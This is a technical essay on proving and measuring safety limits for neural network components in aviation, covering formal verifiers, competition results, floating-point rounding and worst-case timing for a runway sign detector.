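*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a framework with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may set an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out. It covers every case in the world model, including those that no tester thought to try.

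The National Academies report points out that, for large vision networks, it isn't clear how anyone could specify that an image contains a car, a pedestrian or a "No Entry" sign. A sign can be tilted, faded or half hidden behind a baggage cart, and a definition in terms of pixels would have to cover every variation. Without such a definition, a verifier has no property to prove, so the report concludes that engineers have to fall back on testing.

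Supporters of guarantees could reply that the specification doesn't need to mention pixels. It could require an alert within a certain time whenever a sign stands within 85 metres of an aircraft taxiing at up to 30 knots. The world model would then describe how a sign produces an image in each kind of light.

Someone still has to show that the model of paint, light and lens matches real airports. Littlewood and Strigini made the general point in 1993 that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its environment, which may differ from the real ones. Engineers in other fields add a design margin to cover the difference, but it is less clear what such a margin would be for software. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini added that proof tools had improved, but nobody was collecting evidence of how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

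For the sign detector, the objection is convincing about recognising signs. Nobody can yet prove that the network will detect every "No Entry" sign in the ODD, so the miss rate has to come from tests. But it doesn't apply to every property of the component. A team can prove that the confirmation logic counts correctly, or that an answer arrives on time, without defining what a sign looks like.

General-purpose AI models are much further from this kind of guarantee. They have no agreed ODD with known frequencies, and their users choose the inputs. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning, the training stage in which developers reward a model for good results. The guidelines don't cover deployment. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the company called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged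 that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power, which it attributed to the complexity that emerges at each new level of capability. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the debate about safety cases for the most advanced models as "nascent".

### Four numbers from the sign detector

Two of the five reasons for a bound apply to the sign detector's miss rate, because the light can change and a vandal could alter a sign. Since nobody can supply a bound, the systems team must handle both risks outside the network. It can track the share of low-sun approaches and ask airports to inspect their signs, and the pilot's lookout remains as a fallback.

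Latency, the time from an image to its answer, needs two kinds of evidence. Simple logic can enforce the 100-millisecond limit from the first section by discarding late answers, but each discarded answer counts as a miss. If 0.1% of answers are late at random, a miss rate of 0.1 rises only to 0.1009 (author's calculation). But if the computer overheats and seven answers in a row are late, the component fails even when the network would have recognised the sign, so the hardware team has to measure how often late answers occur together on one approach.

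The output range is simpler to enforce. If the network gives each image a score from 0 to 1, the function in its last layer may guarantee this range in theory, but a computing error can still produce an invalid value. A few lines of code can discard such values, so the team has little reason to rely on tests.

No one can prove a limit on how hot or cold the weather around the camera will get, and last year's records don't rule out a hotter summer. The camera's datasheet gives the temperature range in which it works. When the camera leaves that range, a temperature sensor can trigger a fallback that switches off the alert and tells the crew. Past temperatures can still help estimate how often crews will be without the alert.

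In this table, the target of 2 in 10,000 comes from Pai, and the other limits are illustrative.

| Question | Miss rate | Latency | Output range | Camera temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the requirement? | At most 2 failures to confirm a sign in 10,000 approaches | No answer in use is older than 100 ms | Every score in use is from 0 to 1 | No alert relies on a camera outside −20 to 60 °C |
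| What can one exceedance do? | Leave the pilot without an alert | Put an outdated answer into the count | Disrupt the confirmation logic | Spoil every image on an approach |
| Can tests show that the requirement holds? | Yes, with 15,000 failure-free approaches | No, only how often answers are late | No, only how often scores are invalid | No, only how often it was too hot or cold |
| Could someone choose the inputs? | Yes, by altering a sign | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
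| Could the distribution shift? | Yes, with more low sun | Yes, with heat or added software | Yes, with a new software version | Yes, with new airports |
| Does another team's proof use it? | No | Yes, the proof that alerts come in time | Yes, the proof of the confirmation logic | No, but the network's guarantee assumes it |
| What should the team do? | Measure it by approach and track the mix of conditions | Enforce it and measure how late answers cluster | Enforce it | Use the datasheet range, a sensor and a fallback |

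## Proving a bound on a neural network

Engineers can prove some narrow statements about a neural network, though nobody can yet prove that the sign detector will find every "No Entry" sign. They use a verifier, a program that takes a network, a set of inputs and a property, and tries to prove that every input in the set gives an output with that property. As an illustration, the set could contain every version of one photograph in which each pixel is up to 1% brighter or darker, and the property could be that the network's score for "sign" stays above 0.5. There are far too many versions to test individually, so the verifier has to analyze the network's arithmetic.

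A verifier can report that a property is true, that it is false, or that the result is unknown. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) calls a verifier sound if every property it reports as true is true, and complete if it reports every true property as true.

A systems team needs soundness above all, because an unsound verifier can put a false bound into the limit record, whereas an incomplete one wastes time by returning "unknown". Szász and colleagues point out that completeness alone is easy to achieve. A program could search for a counterexample, an input that breaks the property, and return "true" whenever it finds none. It would be complete because a true property has no counterexamples, but unsound because it could miss a counterexample to a false property. For the same reason, a clean test run does not prove that a bound holds.

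### A network small enough to check by hand

This network has two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each between 0 and 1. (The network and all calculations from it are the author's own.)

*h*₁ = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂)

*h*₂ = max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1)

*y* = *h*₁ + *h*₂

The function max(0, *z*), known as a ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A ReLU unit is "on" when it outputs a positive number and "off" when it outputs zero. We want to know how large the output *y* can get.

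If a tester tried 1,000 random pairs of inputs, the largest output would be about 0.998 on average. It would almost certainly stay below 1, because *y* reaches 1 only when *x*₁ is exactly 1.

Interval propagation follows the lowest and highest possible values through the network. Both *x*₁ − *x*₂ and *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1 lie between −1 and 1, so *h*₁ and *h*₂ each lie between 0 and 1, and *y* is at most 2. This bound is sound but loose. *h*₁ can equal 1 only when *x*₂ is 0, and *h*₂ can equal 1 only when *x*₂ is 1. Interval propagation doesn't account for the units' shared inputs, so it adds two maximums that can't occur together.

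Splitting the problem into cases gives the exact answer:

- If both units are off, *y* = 0.
- If only the first is on, *y* = *x*₁ − *x*₂, which is at most 1.
- If only the second is on, *y* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1, which is at most 1.
- If both are on, *y* = 2*x*₁ − 1, which is at most 1.

The inputs *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 0.5 give exactly 1, so no lower bound is possible. The three kinds of number always come in the same order:

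sampled maximum (0.998) ≤ true maximum (1) ≤ proven bound (2 from intervals, 1 from cases)

The true maximum of *y* is at least the largest sampled value and at most the proven bound. If the systems team needs *y* to stay below 1.2, sampling can't show that it does, and the interval bound is too loose to prove it.

### Tighter bounds

Linear bound propagation replaces each ReLU with straight lines that enclose it. For *z* between −1 and 1, max(0, *z*) never rises above the line (*z* + 1)/2. This gives:

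*h*₁ ≤ (*x*₁ − *x*₂ + 1)/2

*h*₂ ≤ (*x*₁ + *x*₂)/2

*y* ≤ *x*₁ + 1/2 ≤ 1.5

The bound falls from 2 to 1.5 because the method writes each unit in terms of the inputs, so *x*₂ cancels when it adds the two units.

Branch and bound splits the problem only where the bound is still too loose. To prove that *y* stays below 1.2, a verifier could first split on whether *x*₁ is smaller than *x*₂. If it is, *h*₁ is zero and the linear bound on *y* is at most 1, so this case needs no more work. In the other case, the linear bound is still 1.5, so the verifier splits again on whether the second unit is on. The bound is then at most 1 in both parts, and the proof has needed three cases instead of four. The saving matters more in larger networks, since 300 units have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations of on and off.

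Exact methods use general-purpose solvers on the whole problem. In mixed-integer programming, each ReLU gets a variable that is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off, and everything else becomes linear equations and inequalities. For the small network, the solver would return the maximum, 1, along with an input that reaches it. Other tools use satisfiability solvers, which search for an input that meets a list of logical and arithmetic conditions.

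Szász and colleagues note that these problems are NP-complete, so all known methods can take a very long time in the worst case. Some tools therefore first use bound propagation to find units that are always on or always off, since these need no variable. Szász and colleagues also warn that shortcuts inside a solver can make a supposedly exact method unsound.

A Lipschitz bound limits how quickly the output can change. If a network's Lipschitz constant is *L*, moving the input by a distance *d* changes the output by at most *L* × *d*. Engineers can get an upper bound on *L* by multiplying the largest stretching factors of the layers. In the small network, each layer stretches distances by at most √2, so *L* is at most 2. At the centre of the square, where both inputs are 0.5, the output is 0. The farthest points of the square are about 0.707 from the centre, so the output is at most about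 1.41 anywhere in the square.

This calculation takes little compute, but the overestimates from each layer multiply together. If the factors for ten layers were each twice as large as necessary, the final bound would be 1,024 times too large.

| Method | Result for the small network | Can show that *y* stays below 1.2? |
|---|---|---|
| Largest of 1,000 random samples | About 0.998 | No |
| Interval propagation | At most 2 | No |
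| Linear bound propagation | At most 1.5 | No |
| Lipschitz bound from the centre | At most 1.41 | No |
| Branch and bound, or an exact solver | At most 1 | Yes |

### A certificate that rests on sampling

Randomised smoothing can handle networks that are too large for these methods, but it changes the component. Instead of classifying an image once, the component makes many copies, adds random noise to each and returns the most common answer. Suppose the noise has a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*, and the network answers "sign" on a noisy copy with probability *p*, which is above one half. A theorem then guarantees that "sign" remains the most likely answer for every image within this distance of the original:

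*R* = *σ* × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the value below which a fraction *p* of the standard normal distribution lies. The distance between two images is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel differences.

The theorem is exact, but nobody knows *p*, so the team has to estimate it from a sample. Suppose the network answers "sign" on all 1,000 noisy copies of an image. By the rule of three, the 95% lower limit on *p* is 0.997, and Φ⁻¹(0.997) is about 2.75. If *σ* is a quarter of the full brightness range, *R* is 0.69. In a grey image of 64 by 64 pixels, this allows every pixel to change by about 1% of the range. (The example is illustrative and the arithmetic the author's own.)

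Each such certificate has up to a 5% chance of overstating *R*. A team can reduce that chance to 0.1%, which shrinks *R* only to 0.62. Even then, the certificate is a measured number with a confidence level, and the limit record should label it that way. The certificate also applies only to the component that takes the vote, so with 1,000 copies of each image, the sign detector would have to run its network 12,000 times in the 1.2 seconds available at top taxiing speed.

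### What verifiers could handle in 2026

Researchers compare verifiers in an annual competition, where the organisers run every tool on rented computers of equal cost. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) reported eight teams and 25 benchmarks in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. A year later, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) reported 13 tools and 30 benchmarks in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

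The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound and runs on graphics processors. In the main track it settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems, proving 1,982 properties and refuting 1,182. This table shows its results on eight benchmarks:

| Task | Parameters | Inputs | Proven | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
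| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Aircraft taxiing, with generated images | 203,000 | 4 | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| Indoor objects seen by a moving camera | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 5,376 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Small photographs, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Small photographs, vision transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
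| Traffic signs | 905,000 to 1.7 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Large photographs (VGGNet-16) | 138 million | 150,000 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The tool settled every problem on the network with 138 million parameters but left many open on transformers, which have a more complicated design but only about 70,000 parameters. The size of the input set also matters, and some problems for the largest network change only one pixel. The proportion of problems settled also depends on how researchers chose them. The vision transformer set, for example, leaves out problems that a simple method could already prove.

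The traffic-sign result is the most discouraging for the sign detector. The traffic-sign networks restrict most of their weights to +1 or −1 to save memory and energy, and two of the three classify more than 95% of German test images correctly. Yet no tool proved any robustness property for them, and α,β-CROWN found a damaging change to the image in 36 of 45 problems.

The set of inputs for which a bound can be proved can be much smaller than an ODD. The indoor benchmark uses camera movements as small as 0.00025 degrees, while the illustrative condition table for the sign detector allows the camera to turn by up to 3 degrees, 12,000 times as much (author's calculation).

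Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this lowers its accuracy. Ladner and colleagues report results for networks trained this way on small photographs. When each pixel could change by up to 2/255 of the brightness range, one network classified 83.5% of test images correctly, and the verifier could prove that 66.0% stayed correct under every such change. For changes of up to 8/255, the figures for a similar network were 57.2% and 35.5%.

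Each certificate counted in the 66.0% is a proof about one test image and its close neighbours, but the 66.0% is a rate measured on the test images. An image the camera takes in service has no certificate unless someone runs the verifier on it, and the competition allowed 100 seconds or more per image for many of these problems.

### Verifiers that give wrong answers

A tool that implements a sound method can still give wrong answers. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. One unfinished tool gave 955 such answers, which its developer attributes partly to a last-minute bug. Even α,β-CROWN gave one, on a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples.

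The true count could be higher, because the organisers usually don't know the right answer. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to produce a counterexample. If no tool finds one, a false proof goes unnoticed. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. This could be an advance, but ACT received ten penalties elsewhere, and the benchmark's designers warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound tools, because they removed most problems with known counterexamples.

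Some entrants report properties as true without attempting a strict proof. SobolBox searches for the extremes of the output and reports a property as true if the extremes it found don't break it. Its developer describes such results as "high-confidence but unsound". It received no penalties for the 115 properties it reported as true on ACAS Xu, but it was penalized for 2 of its 21 answers on a set of image-generating networks. The competition's tables list both strict proofs and results like these under "verified", so a systems engineer who sees that word in a limit record should ask which tool produced the result.

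### Two aviation networks

ACAS Xu uses 45 small networks to advise aircraft on turns that avoid collisions. Each has 300 ReLU units and five inputs that describe the state of the aircraft. Researchers wrote ten properties, of which four apply to all 45 networks and the other six apply to a single network each, making 186 problems. The earliest attempts took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

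Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment maker, supplied the networks for the remaining life of aircraft parts. They estimate how long a part such as a bearing or pump will last from a series of sensor readings. The company wanted a realistic test case because certification authorities will expect evidence that a network has no unintended behaviour. Collins defined three kinds of property:

- **Robustness:** the estimate stays within limits when 2 to 16 readings change by 5% to 40%.
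- **Monotonicity:** the estimate moves in the expected direction when readings shift by 5% to 20%.
- **If-then:** when readings lie in given ranges, the estimate lies in an expected range.

Seven tools agreed on all 62 problems, proving 45 properties and refuting 17. The refutations are also useful, because each comes with a set of readings that violates the property. After examining the readings, engineers can retrain the network, narrow its ODD or decide that the property was too strict.

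The first two kinds of property apply only near readings picked at random from a test set. A proof that 16 readings can change safely around one recorded flight doesn't cover the next flight. The if-then properties cover whole ranges of readings, so a maintenance planner can use them more directly. Engineers can write such properties here because, unlike a camera pixel, each input has a physical meaning.

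The taxiing benchmark avoids this problem by putting an image generator in front of the network. The generator turns the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers for the surroundings into a picture of the taxiway. The verifier then has four inputs instead of thousands of pixels, and an engineer can state the input set in metres and degrees. But the proof covers only pictures that the generator can produce.

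### Working backwards from the aircraft

A systems team can also start from the aircraft and work out how wrong a network can be before the aircraft is in danger. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) does this for an experimental system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. The system's network, TaxiNet, uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the line and its heading error. A controller then steers left, right or straight ahead. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line, and its heading must stay within 35 degrees of the line's direction.

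Păsăreanu and colleagues left TaxiNet out of the proof. They modelled the controller and the aircraft's movement as a finite set of states, with three bands for position and three for heading. After checking that the aircraft stays safe if all of TaxiNet's estimates are right, they let the estimates take any value and searched backwards from the unsafe states. They forbade any estimate after which nothing could keep the aircraft out of an unsafe state.

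The remaining sequences of estimates form the weakest assumption. The modelled aircraft stays safe with any network that satisfies this assumption. It is called "weakest" because it excludes only sequences that can lead to an unsafe state.

Suppose the aircraft is more than 2.7 metres to the right of the line and points more than 11.66 degrees further right. Only a left turn is safe, and the controller turns left for just three of the nine possible estimates:

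- near the line, pointing right
- right of the line, pointing roughly straight
- right of the line, pointing right

The first two are wrong, but their errors don't matter. If the aircraft is equally far right but points straight ahead, six of the nine estimates are acceptable, because the controller only has to avoid turning right. An ordinary accuracy figure would count all of these errors equally.

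The weakest assumption was small enough for engineers to read. With three position bands, it had 7 states, while the controller and aircraft had 99. With 101 bands, it had 301 states, compared with 92,709 for the controller and aircraft, and a laptop calculated it in 82 seconds. Păsăreanu and colleagues report that their industry partner uses the resulting rules to help set requirements for the network.

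The result depends on a very simple model of the aircraft, in which it starts on the centre line and nothing pushes it off. One version of the assumption uses only the network's estimates, because the aircraft's true position isn't available in service. A network that always output "on the line, pointing straight", whatever the camera showed, would satisfy this version even if a crosswind were pushing a real aircraft off the pavement. The rules that compare estimates with true positions would reveal this fault in a test, as long as the test included images from off the line.

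Păsăreanu and colleagues consider it infeasible to prove that the camera and network together meet the assumption. The systems team therefore has a proof that the aircraft is safe if the assumption holds, and a measurement of how often it holds. A companion study, *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023), replaces the camera and network with a table of how often each true state led to each estimate on a representative set of images, and uses the table to calculate probabilities for the whole system. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) refines this with separate tables for bright and dark conditions.

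Working backwards for the sign detector gives a requirement on sequences of answers, because the sixth detection has to arrive before the aircraft reaches the point where the crew must react. At 30 knots, this means six detections out of twelve answers. At 20 knots, the network has about 4.4 seconds instead of 1.2. If the logic keeps checking the latest twelve answers, the network has more than 40 answers in which to get six detections within any twelve consecutive ones. The figures for 20 knots are the author's arithmetic from Pai's values. The same network could therefore be adequate at 20 knots but inadequate at 30, which a single miss rate per image doesn't show.

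### Assumptions that researchers leave out

A proof about a model applies to a real aircraft only if the proof's assumptions hold for that aircraft. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, examined how researchers state such assumptions for cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment. They read 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 on control, verification and runtime protection, and extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees.

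They then gave each assumption one or more labels. Of the 637 labels, 53.8% concerned modelling, such as how a paper simplifies the system or how closely its model matches reality. Only 8.5% concerned sensing or perception. Assumptions specific to neural networks were also rare, even though many of the systems contained networks. Safety was the most common kind of guarantee, with 27% of the labels, but perception made up a smaller share of the assumptions behind safety guarantees than of those behind feasibility or performance guarantees.

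Li and colleagues also give an example of a well-stated assumption. In one paper on lost sensor measurements, the proof of safety holds only if at most *k* measurements are missing in every window of *m*. The sign detector's requirement has the same form, with at most six misses in twelve answers, and both teams can check a log against it.

The 8.5% is a rough figure. Li and colleagues assigned the labels by hand, and they acknowledge that their broad "abstraction" label may include some assumptions about sensors. They also searched for papers with explicit guarantees, which probably excluded many on perception, and some papers may have left out assumptions because of page limits. The survey covers published research, so it can't show what aircraft or car makers document internally. Still, a systems team that borrows a published proof is likely to find that it makes unstated assumptions about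 the camera and the network.

Li and colleagues ask researchers to state limits on noise, lost data and delay, along with the minimum detection rate and properties of the network such as its Lipschitz bound, and to test how the guarantee changes when these figures get worse. This would help a systems team more than a list of assumptions alone, because the team could see whether the proof still holds if the hardware team offers a noisier camera.

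### What a proof must carry

Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, argue that even a verified property of a model gives practical assurance only when someone connects it to the requirements of the system. The team that receives a proof can make that connection only if it knows exactly what the verifier proved. For one proof about the sign detector, the limit record could contain these entries, all illustrative:

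| Item | Entry | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Input set | Reference image 214, with each pixel changed by at most 1/255 of the brightness range, after pre-processing | A reader takes the proof to cover every sign, or to apply to raw camera images |
| Property | The score for "sign" stays above 0.6 | The systems team can't tell whether this satisfies its own threshold of 0.5 |
| Result | Proven for every input in the set | A reader confuses "proven" with "no counterexample found" |
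| Model version | Network file and a fingerprint calculated from its contents | Someone retrains the network and keeps the old proof |
| Tool | Name, version, settings and whether the method is sound | Nobody can tell which proofs to repeat when the tool turns out to have a bug |
| Arithmetic | Exact real numbers, or a named number format and order of operations | The computer on the aircraft rounds differently and exceeds the bound |

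The property should also come as a file that a verifier can read, because an English sentence leaves room for interpretation. But Ladner and colleagues explain that the first version of the competition's property format had no precise grammar, so each tool read it slightly differently. The version released in 2026 fixes this, and the record should name the version it uses. A property file in this format describes a counterexample, so the answer "unsat" (unsatisfiable) means that no counterexample exists and the property holds. A systems engineer who doesn't know this could easily mistake "unsat" for a failure.

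A refutation is easy to check, because anyone can run the counterexample through the network. When a verifier reports a proof, it usually supplies nothing that can be checked as easily. Ladner and colleagues say a long-term goal for the competition is for tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check. Until tools routinely do this, the systems team can run a second verifier on the same network and property files. The two tools should share as little code as possible, since a bug in a common library could cause the same error in both.

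## Checking a limit on the hardware that will run it

A model team usually trains and tests its network on a workstation, while an aircraft carries a smaller computer built to survive heat and vibration. In *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel tested an earlier sign classifier on a PC and left out embedded hardware because they saw no significant difference from testing conventional software. The test methods may well be the same, but the results can differ because the aircraft's computer may round numbers differently or take longer to respond, and its memory may corrupt the stored network. The hardware team has to tell the other teams how large these effects can get.

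### One sum with two answers

Computers usually store numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. Single precision keeps 24 binary digits and double precision keeps 53. Szász and colleagues give the example of 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which should equal 1. In single precision the answer is 0, because 2²⁴ + 1 needs 25 binary digits and the computer rounds it to 2²⁴. In double precision the answer is 1. The order of operations also matters, since even single precision gives 1 if the computer subtracts first and then adds 1.

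Each unit in a network adds up hundreds or thousands of products. Engineers rarely choose the order of addition, which depends on the processor, the software library and even the batch size (the number of images processed together). When many parallel circuits contribute to one sum, the order can change from run to run. On such a processor, an image that scores very close to the detection threshold could count as a detection in one run and a miss in the next, although Pai treats a network that no longer learns as deterministic.

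*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) compares five ways of computing the same kind of network layer, two on CPUs and three on GPUs. The rounding errors usually differed after only one layer. One of the methods, Winograd, is faster but less accurate than the others, so a hardware team that switches to it to meet a deadline will also change the network's scores.

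A measured miss rate is easier to recheck on the aircraft's computer than a proof is, because the model team can repeat its test there with the final software. The result then includes any effect of rounding.

### Proofs about a network that nobody runs

The verifiers in the previous section analyze an ideal network that calculates exactly. Szász and colleagues call a verifier theoretically sound if every property it reports as true holds for that ideal network. They call it practically sound if those properties also hold for the deployed network, with its precision, its rounding and every order of operations that could occur. They tested eight verifiers on networks built to react to these numerical details, and none was practically sound. One of the eight was β-CROWN, which the winner of the 2026 verification competition builds on.

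A verifier that uses more precise arithmetic still proves bounds only for the ideal network. Interval propagation gives valid bounds for the deployed network if it uses the same order of operations, precision and rounding. If the order is unknown or varies, the verifier needs to find the one that gives the most extreme result. Szász and colleagues suspect that no efficient method can always find this order, and they show that obvious guesses, such as adding the largest numbers first, can be wrong. A systems team that wants a proof should therefore ask for a computer that always adds in the same documented order, even if it is slower.

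How much this matters depends on how narrowly a proof succeeds. Jia and Rinard found false proofs for networks that nobody had tampered with, but only after dimming each image until the proof barely held. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, searched for false certificates on three ordinary image networks. In single precision, the search found them only for changes to the image of about two millionths or less, but in half precision, which keeps 11 binary digits, it found them for changes thousands of times larger.

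Murray found no false certificates in single precision for changes of the size the certificates were meant to cover, although his search could have missed some. After he altered the weights to increase rounding errors, at least 24 of 9,549 certified images of handwritten digits had false certificates, while the network's accuracy fell by less than 0.1 percentage points. The main concerns for a systems team are low precision, networks from suppliers it doesn't trust, and proofs that hold by a very small margin.

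### Allowing for rounding in the proof

Murray also offers a remedy. His method starts from the Lipschitz bound described in the previous section. If the best score exceeds the runner-up by more than *L* × *d*, where *L* is the Lipschitz constant for that difference, moving the input by a distance *d* can't alter the answer. Rounding itself has no Lipschitz constant, because it can shift the output by a fixed amount however close two images are. Murray therefore adds two allowances:

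score difference > *L* × *d* + *E*₁ + *E*₂

*E*₁ covers rounding on the original image, since the computer has already rounded the scores that the team observes. *E*₂ covers the worst rounding on any altered image within distance *d*. Suppose the difference is 0.80 and *L* × *d* is 0.60. If the two allowances add up to 0.11, the certificate holds, and if they add up to 0.25, it doesn't. (These figures are illustrative.)

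The allowances come from a bound on the error in a sum of *n* products. Apart from a tiny term for numbers near zero, the error is at most this fraction of the sum of the products' absolute values:

(1 + *u*)^*n* − 1

Here *u* is the largest relative error in one rounding, 2⁻²⁴ for single precision and 2⁻¹¹ for half. The bound holds for any order of addition. For 1,000 products whose absolute values add up to 100, the error is at most 0.006 in single precision and 63 in half precision (author's calculation). Real errors are usually far smaller because some roundings go up and others down, but a proof can't rely on this. Murray's tool certified nothing in half precision. Many chips store numbers in half precision and add them in single precision, so the hardware team has to state both formats.

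Errors also grow from layer to layer, because each layer can stretch the error it receives and then adds its own. If each of ten layers doubled the incoming error and added 0.001, the total would reach about 1 (an illustrative calculation). To avoid some of this pessimism, a team can also run the network in double precision before deployment. The measured difference between the two runs then replaces the worst case for the original image, and the measured size of the numbers inside the network tightens the bound for its neighbours. This table shows the share of test examples that Murray could certify in single precision:

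| Test data | Ignoring rounding | Allowing for rounding | With double-precision measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Handwritten characters, 62 classes | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| Particle physics measurements | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| Small colour photographs | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

Murray attributes the difference between the networks for photographs and for the 62 classes of characters to the size of the input relative to the change the network has to withstand. This ratio is 207 for the photographs and 35 for the characters. Rounding errors grow with the numbers in the image, and a small permitted change leaves little room for them. The size of the network doesn't explain the difference, because both networks have the same hidden layers.

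That is discouraging for the sign detector, because the photographs are only 32 by 32 pixels. The method also covers only networks in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, and Pai's detector is convolutional. Murray checked the mathematics with a proof assistant but did not check the program that issues the certificates.

A limit record should specify which number format and which orders of addition a proof covers, even when the verifier is described as "floating-point sound". Murray uses that phrase for ERAN, an existing verifier, but Szász and colleagues found that DeepPoly, the method behind the version of ERAN that Murray tested, missed differences in both precision and order of addition.

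### Using whole numbers instead

Fixed-point arithmetic stores every value as a whole number of equal steps, such as 1/128. Whole numbers add up to the same total in any order, unless the total exceeds the largest number the computer can hold. If weights and inputs lie between −127 and 127, each product is at most 16,129. A 32-bit sum can therefore hold 133,144 products without overflowing, while a 16-bit sum could overflow at the third (author's calculations). The program rounds only when it rescales a result, and rounding to the nearest step changes the result by at most half a step.

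Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic with bounded rounding as a way to achieve practically sound verification, though they didn't test it. Jia and Rinard also suggest it. Fixed-point arithmetic looks like the more practical option for a team that needs proofs and can choose its hardware.

But converting trained weights to these steps, called quantisation, changes the network slightly. A weight of 0.3 becomes 38/128, or about 0.297. Earlier test results and proofs apply to the original network, and comparing only average performance can hide losses in particular conditions. Suppose the quantised version finds 7 more signs in good light and 12 fewer in low sun in the illustrative test set from the first section. Overall recall falls only from 90% to 89.5%, but recall in low sun falls from 36% to 24%.

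### How long one answer can take

The worst-case execution time is the longest a program can take on a given computer. Engineers can use static analysis to calculate an upper limit for it without running the program. They trace every path through the program, find the maximum number of times each loop can repeat, work out the longest time for each step and add up the times along the slowest path. Most networks suit this method because they do the same calculations for every image. One exception is a detector that first proposes regions of the image and then examines each one, unless the program caps the number of regions.

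The difficult part is bounding the time each step takes. As an illustration, suppose the network reads from memory a million times, and each read takes 2 nanoseconds from the processor's small, fast cache or 80 from main memory. If the analysis can prove that at least 95% of reads come from the cache, reading takes at most 5.9 milliseconds. If it can't prove anything about the cache, it has to assume that every read comes from main memory, and the limit rises to 80 milliseconds. Either limit is proven only if the model of the processor is right and includes delays from other programs that share the memory.

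The most common alternative is to run the program many times and add a margin to the longest time. The slowest of 10,000 answers in the earlier example took 38 milliseconds, so a 20% margin gives about 46 milliseconds. This method takes little effort and uses the real computer, but nothing in the data justifies 20% rather than 50%. The test is more useful if the hardware team heats the computer to its limit and runs every other program that could compete with the network, although the resulting limit is still measured rather than proven.

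Extreme-value methods try to derive the margin from the data. The team looks only at the slowest runs, fits a curve to them and extends it to times that it has never observed. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 answers took more than 30 milliseconds, and exceeded it by 2 milliseconds on average. The usual formula for the probability of exceeding 30 by more than *y* milliseconds is:

0.01 × (1 + *ξy*/*σ*)^(−1/*ξ*)

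The scale *σ* describes how far the slow answers spread, and the shape *ξ* describes how quickly they become rarer. If *ξ* is zero, the formula becomes 0.01 × *e*^(−*y*/*σ*). All three curves in this table match the average excess of 2 milliseconds (illustrative data, author's calculations):

| Shape *ξ* | Time exceeded once in 10,000 answers | Time exceeded once in a billion answers |
|---|---|---|
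| −0.2 | 37 ms | 42 ms |
| 0 | 39 ms | 62 ms |
| 0.2 | 42 ms | 223 ms |

The curves almost agree within the range of the test, and with 100 slow answers, the team can estimate the shape only to within about 0.2. The team therefore can't tell whether the billionth answer takes 42 milliseconds or 223. The method also assumes that runs are close to independent, that test conditions match those in service, and that no new cause of delay appears beyond the slowest observation. If the computer slows down sharply above a temperature that the test never reached, all three rows are wrong. An extrapolated time is still a measured number, and the record should name the assumptions behind it.

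Graphics processors are particularly hard to analyse. They run thousands of small tasks that compete for memory, and manufacturers publish few details of how the chip schedules them. Outsiders can therefore seldom build a reliable model for static analysis. A team that uses a graphics processor will usually have to measure its timing under heavy load and enforce a limit on late answers.

Processing images in batches makes these chips more efficient but delays the first image in each batch. At ten images a second, the first image in a batch of four waits 0.3 seconds for the fourth. Batch size can also change the order in which numbers are added, so the hardware team should tell the model team before changing the batch size.

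### Twelve answers in 1.2 seconds

The sign detector must produce results quickly and frequently. At 30 knots (15.43 metres a second), reaction and braking leave 18.9 of the 85 metres for detection, or about 1.22 seconds.

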